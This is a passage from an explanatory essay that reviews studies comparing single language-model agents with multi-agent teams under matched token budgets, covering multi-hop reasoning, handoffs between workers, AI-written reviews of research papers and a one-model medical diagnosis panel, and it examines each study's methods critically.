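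*Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (2026) compared single agents with teams on tasks where an agent serves a user and can change a database. It capped the tokens a team could write, based on what the single agent had spent. The paper notes that the tokens a model reads make up most of the cost, so the result depends on what is held constant. The teams were meant mainly to prevent wrongful changes to the database, but they did not measurably reduce them. Some other failures became cases where the team ran out of budget or took no action. A looser cap might have let more teams finish, but it would also have given them an advantage in computation.

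### One agent against five kinds of team

Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, gave a single agent and five kinds of team the same limit on thinking tokens. Multi-hop questions need several facts in sequence, such as the population of the city where the architect of a certain bridge was born. The questions came from two sets, FRAMES and the four-step part of MuSiQue. The teams worked as follows:

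- Sequential: a planner splits the question into steps, workers solve them in order and an aggregator combines the results.
- Subtasks: workers solve separate parts at the same time.
- Roles: two solvers, a fact extractor and a sceptic all receive the full question, and an aggregator combines their work.
- Debate: two instances answer, then criticise each other, and an aggregator gives the final answer.
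- Ensemble: several instances answer alone and a judge picks one answer.

Each team split its token limit among its workers, so under a 1,000-token limit, each of the four roles got 250 tokens. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers across both question sets and four models: Qwen3 30B, a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro.

| Thinking-token limit | One agent | Sequential | Subtasks | Roles | Debate | Ensemble |
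|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 39.0 | 37.6 | 34.2 | 36.5 | 38.0 | 31.0 |
| 1,000 | 41.8 | 37.9 | 36.9 | 38.1 | 38.8 | 33.3 |
| 2,000 | 42.1 | 38.9 | 38.3 | 39.8 | 40.3 | 37.2 |
| 5,000 | 42.7 | 38.6 | 39.6 | 41.7 | 42.0 | 41.1 |
| 10,000 | 42.6 | 38.7 | 39.9 | 42.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 |

The single agent had the highest average at every limit shown. It led the role team by 3.7 points at 1,000 tokens but only 0.3 at 10,000, so "matched" describes the result at high limits better than the title's "outperform". Several teams did better at a limit of 100 tokens, which was too few for useful reasoning under either arrangement.

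The averages also don't show how results differed between models. On MuSiQue with a 5,000-token limit, the single agent scored 41.9 percent with both the DeepSeek model and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The best team scored 35.7 percent with DeepSeek and 47.0 percent with Gemini. Telling the single Gemini agent to list ambiguities and weigh possible interpretations before answering raised its score to 45.5 percent, closing most of the gap with the best team.

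A single agent and a team with the same token limit did not always use the same number of tokens. With a limit of 1,000 tokens on MuSiQue, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote roughly 220 to 290 visible thinking tokens per question as a single agent and 480 to 570 as a sequential team. The single agent still answered more questions correctly, 33.1 percent compared with 28.7 percent for the team. Qwen used a similar number of tokens in both setups, and its single agent also answered more questions correctly, 26.0 percent compared with 22.9 percent.

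Of the 1,175 MuSiQue questions, Gemini Flash answered 124 correctly only as a single agent and 72 correctly only as a sequential team. The team considered about twice as many people, places and other entities as the single agent did, which sometimes helped it find a correct answer the single agent never reached but sometimes led it to a wrong one. For 23 of the 124 questions that only the single agent got right, the correct answer appeared in the team's reasoning but not in its final answer.

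Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2025) had already reached a similar conclusion about debate in *Multi-LLM-Agents Debate*. They tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks and found that the methods did not consistently beat simpler single-agent strategies, even with extra computation.

### What the messages leave out

Tran and Kiela explain their result with a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can see, and M the messages that team members write from C. If I(Y; X) measures how much X reveals about Y, then:

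I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

An agent that has the full context C could write the same messages M itself and then make the same decision. The best possible decision from C is therefore at least as good as the best possible one from M.

The theorem applies only if the messages contain nothing beyond what C already reveals about the answer. A reviewer with a search tool can add new evidence, and a different model can add facts the first model never learned. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out that having GPT check Claude's report could help. It also assumes that the single agent makes the best possible use of its context, which real models don't.

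To test that assumption, Tran and Kiela damaged the context given to Qwen3 30B. When they replaced 30 percent of the tokens with random ones, the single agent still beat the sequential team. At 70 percent, the team was clearly better. Masking tokens produced the same reversal, but deleting them did not. Adding irrelevant sentences on similar topics narrowed the single agent's lead without removing it. A long report with some irrelevant passages is closer to this last case than to a text of mostly random words.

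### When a fresh worker is worth the handover

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares the drawbacks of keeping one agent and handing over to a fresh one. An agent that keeps working in one context makes more mistakes as the context fills up. A fresh agent avoids this but may lack something the previous one knew. Over a long run, the benefit of avoiding those mistakes can outweigh the harm from lost information, even if the benefit on any one step does not.

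The same model compares one long attempt with many separate ones on an equal budget. Suppose a single attempt fails with probability ε, and a share ρ of that failure is common to every attempt. Adding more attempts can't bring the failure rate below:

ρ × ε

If ε is 20 percent and ρ is one half, the floor is 10 percent. Enough separate attempts will eventually do better than one agent whose failure rate levels off at 12 percent however long it thinks, but not one whose rate levels off at 8 percent. The defects that all three of Haiku's runs missed in the credit memos set a floor of this kind.

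Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Multi-Agent Systems Help?*, tested how much depends on the handover. They compared a team, in which each worker received only a short message from the previous one, with a single agent that followed the same sequence of subtasks and kept everything in one context. Both had the same maximum number of steps, though not the same number of tokens. In their theory, the benefit of each handover is:

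benefit = H(M | m) − β × Δ

Here M is the earlier worker's full context and m is the message it passes on. H(M | m) is how much of M the message leaves out, and Δ is the part of that omitted material the next worker needed. The weight β is larger for stronger models, which are less affected by clutter and so gain less from its removal. The table shows how many percentage points the team gained or lost.

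| Task | What the next worker needs | Qwen2.5 7B | GPT-4o mini | Qwen3.5 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household tasks | An object's location and state | +19.4 | +15.7 | +2.3 |
| Wide web searches | Almost nothing | +7.9 | +6.3 | +2.8 |
| Travel plans, common-sense checks | Mostly local details | +1.1 | +18.3 | +2.8 |
| Online shopping | Prices, features, pages visited | +8.0 | +8.6 | −0.3 |
| Office work | Exact names, times and earlier results | −0.5 | −8.6 | −1.4 |
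| Travel plans, hard constraints | The whole plan | +1.7 | +16.1 | −23.3 |

Short messages worked when the next worker needed little information, and the strongest model gained least from them. However, Yu and colleagues sorted the tasks by judgement and did not measure the terms in the formula. The comparison also slightly favours the team, because the single agent had to follow preset subtasks, which can make it perform worse. On the household tasks, Qwen3.5 27B succeeded 89.5 percent of the time as a team and 90.3 percent as an ordinary single agent. The much weaker Qwen2.5 7B improved from 36.6 percent as an ordinary single agent to 54.5 percent as a team.

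In the bus-lane review, a worker checking one citation needs only the claim and the source, so a short message is enough, but a worker checking whether the conclusion follows from all the evidence needs most of the report. By this account, a team is better suited to checking citations than to checking the conclusion.

### Tasks that can be divided

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared one agent with four team designs on six sets of tasks, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In independent teams, agents worked alone and a program joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams combined coordination with debate. The last two columns show the relative change from the single agent's average.

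| Task | One agent's success | Worst team | Best team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial research | 34.9% | +57% | +81% |
| Web research | 31.8% | −35% | +9% |
| Office work | 62.9% | −11% | +6% |
| Computer administration and similar tasks | 34.4% | −19% | +2% |
| Fixing software bugs | 52.2% | −15% | −2% |
| Crafting items in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −70% | −39% |

On the financial tasks, one agent could study regulatory news while others read company filings or assessed the effect on operations. The crafting tasks had no parts that agents could usefully work on separately. To make a wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, moved the stone into place and crafted the wall. The team used separate agents to look up the recipe, check an inventory that everyone could already see, and craft the wall. The average change across all tasks and designs was −0.3 percent, but that average is a poor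 predictor of the change on any particular task.

Kim and colleagues also derived a rule of thumb that teams stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 percent of the time. That figure is uncertain because it comes from dividing two coefficients, one of which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Two results also don't fit the rule. Debating teams improved on the single agent in office work, where it succeeded 62.9 percent of the time, and coordinated teams did worse than the single agent in computer administration, where it succeeded 34.4 percent of the time.

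Luck can also create such a pattern. If a single agent happens to score unusually well, an equally good team will look worse by comparison. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* avoids this problem by measuring each model's ability on other tasks.

The study also reports that independent teams "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for centralised ones. These are estimates of the extra work caused by poor coordination, based on the tokens used, rather than counts of wrong answers. The teams' actual failure rates were about 1.1 to 1.3 times the single agent's.

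The financial result is not clearly an equal-token comparison either. Kim and colleagues gave every arrangement the same maximum number of iterations and describe total tokens as matched, but they also report that the teams' token budgets were 1.6 to 6.2 times the single agent's for the same performance. The gain is large enough that some of it might remain under a stricter token limit. The software and administration results are less certain because they cover only 20 tasks per setup.

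### What authors thought of the reviews

These experiments scored answers or completed tasks, whereas a review of a long document has no single right answer. In *Does Multi-Agent Debate Improve AI Feedback on Research Papers?*, Havranek and Irsova (2026) instead asked researchers to rank three AI reports on a paper they had written. The study covered 44 economics meta-analyses, which combine the results of many earlier studies. A leading model wrote one report in a single pass, and two debate tools, mad-research and paper-workshop, wrote the others. The researchers didn't know which system had written which report, and all three reports followed the same template and length limit.

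On average, authors ranked the single pass 0.66 places above mad-research (95 percent interval 0.32 to 1.00) and 0.57 places above paper-workshop (0.16 to 0.95). If every author ranked all three reports without ties, the average positions were about 1.6 for the single pass, 2.2 for paper-workshop and 2.3 for mad-research, where 1 is best. Paper-workshop used about thirty times as many tokens as the single pass, so the difference in budget favoured the team.

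Havranek and Irsova had built both debate tools and expected them to win, and they registered their plan in advance, so their preferences are unlikely to explain the result.

The experiment measured how helpful authors thought each report would be for improving their paper. Their opinions matter because authors ignore feedback they find useless, and they can often tell when a reviewer has misunderstood their method. But an author might rank a report highly because its suggestions are easy to follow, or reject a correct objection that threatens the main result. Nobody counted how many real errors each report found or how many of its criticisms were false. The papers were also finished, so the authors were judging advice they might never act on.

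Keeping the reports to a common length stopped authors from rewarding one just for being longer, but it may also have hidden extra findings. If paper-workshop found more problems with thirty times the computation, it still had to fit them into the same space.

In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed each criticism of papers from Nature-family journals separately for correctness, significance and supporting evidence. Applying this more detailed method to the debate tools could show whether they had raised false objections or buried good ones among minor points.

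Authors who remembered their journal's referee report usually placed it first and never last, but in a separate exercise three AI judges almost always placed the real referee report last. The authors' view may be partly hindsight, since they had probably already used the referee's advice to revise the paper. Among the three AI reports, the Gemini judge would have put paper-workshop first. A preference for its own family's writing can't explain this, because no Gemini model had written any of the reports. With Gemini as the only judge, a study would have found debate worth the money.

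### Favourable results for research papers

That reversal bears directly on the strongest evidence for a review team. Aggarwal, Chithra and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Perform Technical Comprehension of Computer Architecture Papers?*, built Gauntlet, which sends a paper to five reviewers who cannot see one another's work. One examines the hardware mechanism, one the choice of tests and one the simulations. The other two are specialists chosen from about 90 role descriptions to match the paper's topics. A final model call combines the reviews, with instructions to preserve disagreements.

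The researchers used Claude Opus 4.5 to run three versions on 98 papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro compared the analyses three times without being told which version had produced each one.

| Comparison | Winner | Papers won | Average lead, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sentence prompt or detailed expert role | Expert role | 89% | 0.59 |
| One-sentence prompt or Gauntlet | Gauntlet | 99% | 1.04 |
| Detailed expert role or Gauntlet | Gauntlet | 96% | 0.58 |

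Gauntlet beat the single model with the detailed expert role on 94 of the 98 papers. Aggarwal and colleagues conclude that Gauntlet's structure produced the gain, but they report no control with an equal budget. Gauntlet needs at least seven calls (one to identify the topics, five to review and one to combine the reviews), while the single expert had one. Having the single expert write five reviews and then merge them would have tested whether the different roles mattered.

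The choice of judge is an equally serious problem. A Gemini model preferred the more elaborate system in both studies, but the human authors in Havranek and Irsova's study disagreed with it. Aggarwal and colleagues ran a human study, but it compared Gauntlet with graduate students rather than with the single-agent versions. Readers preferred Gauntlet's analysis on 15 of 20 papers and the student's on 4, with one tie. Gauntlet averaged 23.1 points out of 25 and the students 19.2. The readers knew which analysis came from a model, and they were only required to read the abstract and introduction of each paper, so they could not check every technical claim.

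The cases where Gauntlet lost show problems that scores can fail to reflect. One reader gave Gauntlet's analysis 22 points and the student's 17, yet clearly preferred the student's because Gauntlet had confidently misdescribed the paper's main contribution. For another paper, Gauntlet listed trivial weaknesses alongside a serious one, an unvalidated simulator. Its advantage over the single expert was smallest, and sometimes negative, on papers with one main idea, so five specialists might add little for a short report with one central claim.

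An earlier system, *MARG* (2024), had a simpler reason to use a team, since each agent received a different piece of a research paper and they had to communicate to understand the whole. A leader coordinated the work, and separate groups dealt with experiments, clarity and impact. According to Aggarwal and colleagues, this cut the share of generic comments from 60 percent with a single GPT-4 agent to 29 percent. Generic comments, such as requests for more experiments, could apply to almost any paper.

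MARG split papers partly because they did not fit comfortably into the model's context. Several current models have contexts many times longer than a paper, so that part of MARG's advantage may have disappeared. The split also created new problems. *TreeReview* (2025) reports that MARG's agents misplaced the markers for sending messages and broadcast full messages too often. A lower share of generic comments is useful, but it doesn't show that the specific comments are correct.

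### A medical panel played by one model

Microsoft's study in *Science* in October 2026 reported that the company's MAI-DxO system, often presented as evidence for a team of specialists, was right on 83 percent of very hard cases, compared with 36 percent for physicians. This comparison doesn't show whether the panel of specialists helped, because the underlying model might have beaten the physicians without it.

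In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) made the more useful comparison. They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into exercises where a model had to ask questions and order tests before giving a diagnosis. A second model held the case file and revealed only what the first model asked for.

In MAI-DxO, one language model plays five roles: keeping a ranked list of likely diseases, choosing tests, arguing against the leading diagnosis, opposing wasteful tests and checking for consistency. The table compares OpenAI's o3 with and without this panel. The costs are estimated charges for visits and medical tests, not the cost of running the model.

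| Arrangement | Correct diagnoses | Average medical cost |
|---|---|---|
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with the panel, cheaper version | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with the panel, most accurate version | 85.5% | $7,184 |

Of the 304 cases, o3 alone solved 239, the cheaper version 243 and the most accurate version 260. The cheaper version solved only four more cases than o3 alone, but cut medical costs by about 70 percent. The most accurate version solved 21 more than o3 alone. These totals appear to include the 248 cases available during development, so performance on new cases could differ. Across models from several companies, the average gain was 11 percentage points.

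The panel had advantages besides its roles. When o3 worked alone, its prompt told it to order tests, ask questions and reach a diagnosis, but didn't ask it to rank possible diseases, look for contrary evidence or avoid expensive tests. A single instruction to consider cost might have produced much of the saving. Nori and colleagues also credit methods that combine several model responses, and these methods probably require more computation.

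Because one model plays every role, the result provides little evidence about using different models. It may be better evidence of the value of a good procedure, as the detailed role prompts were earlier. A fairer test would give o3 alone the panel's whole list of duties in one prompt, with the same number of tokens and attempts.
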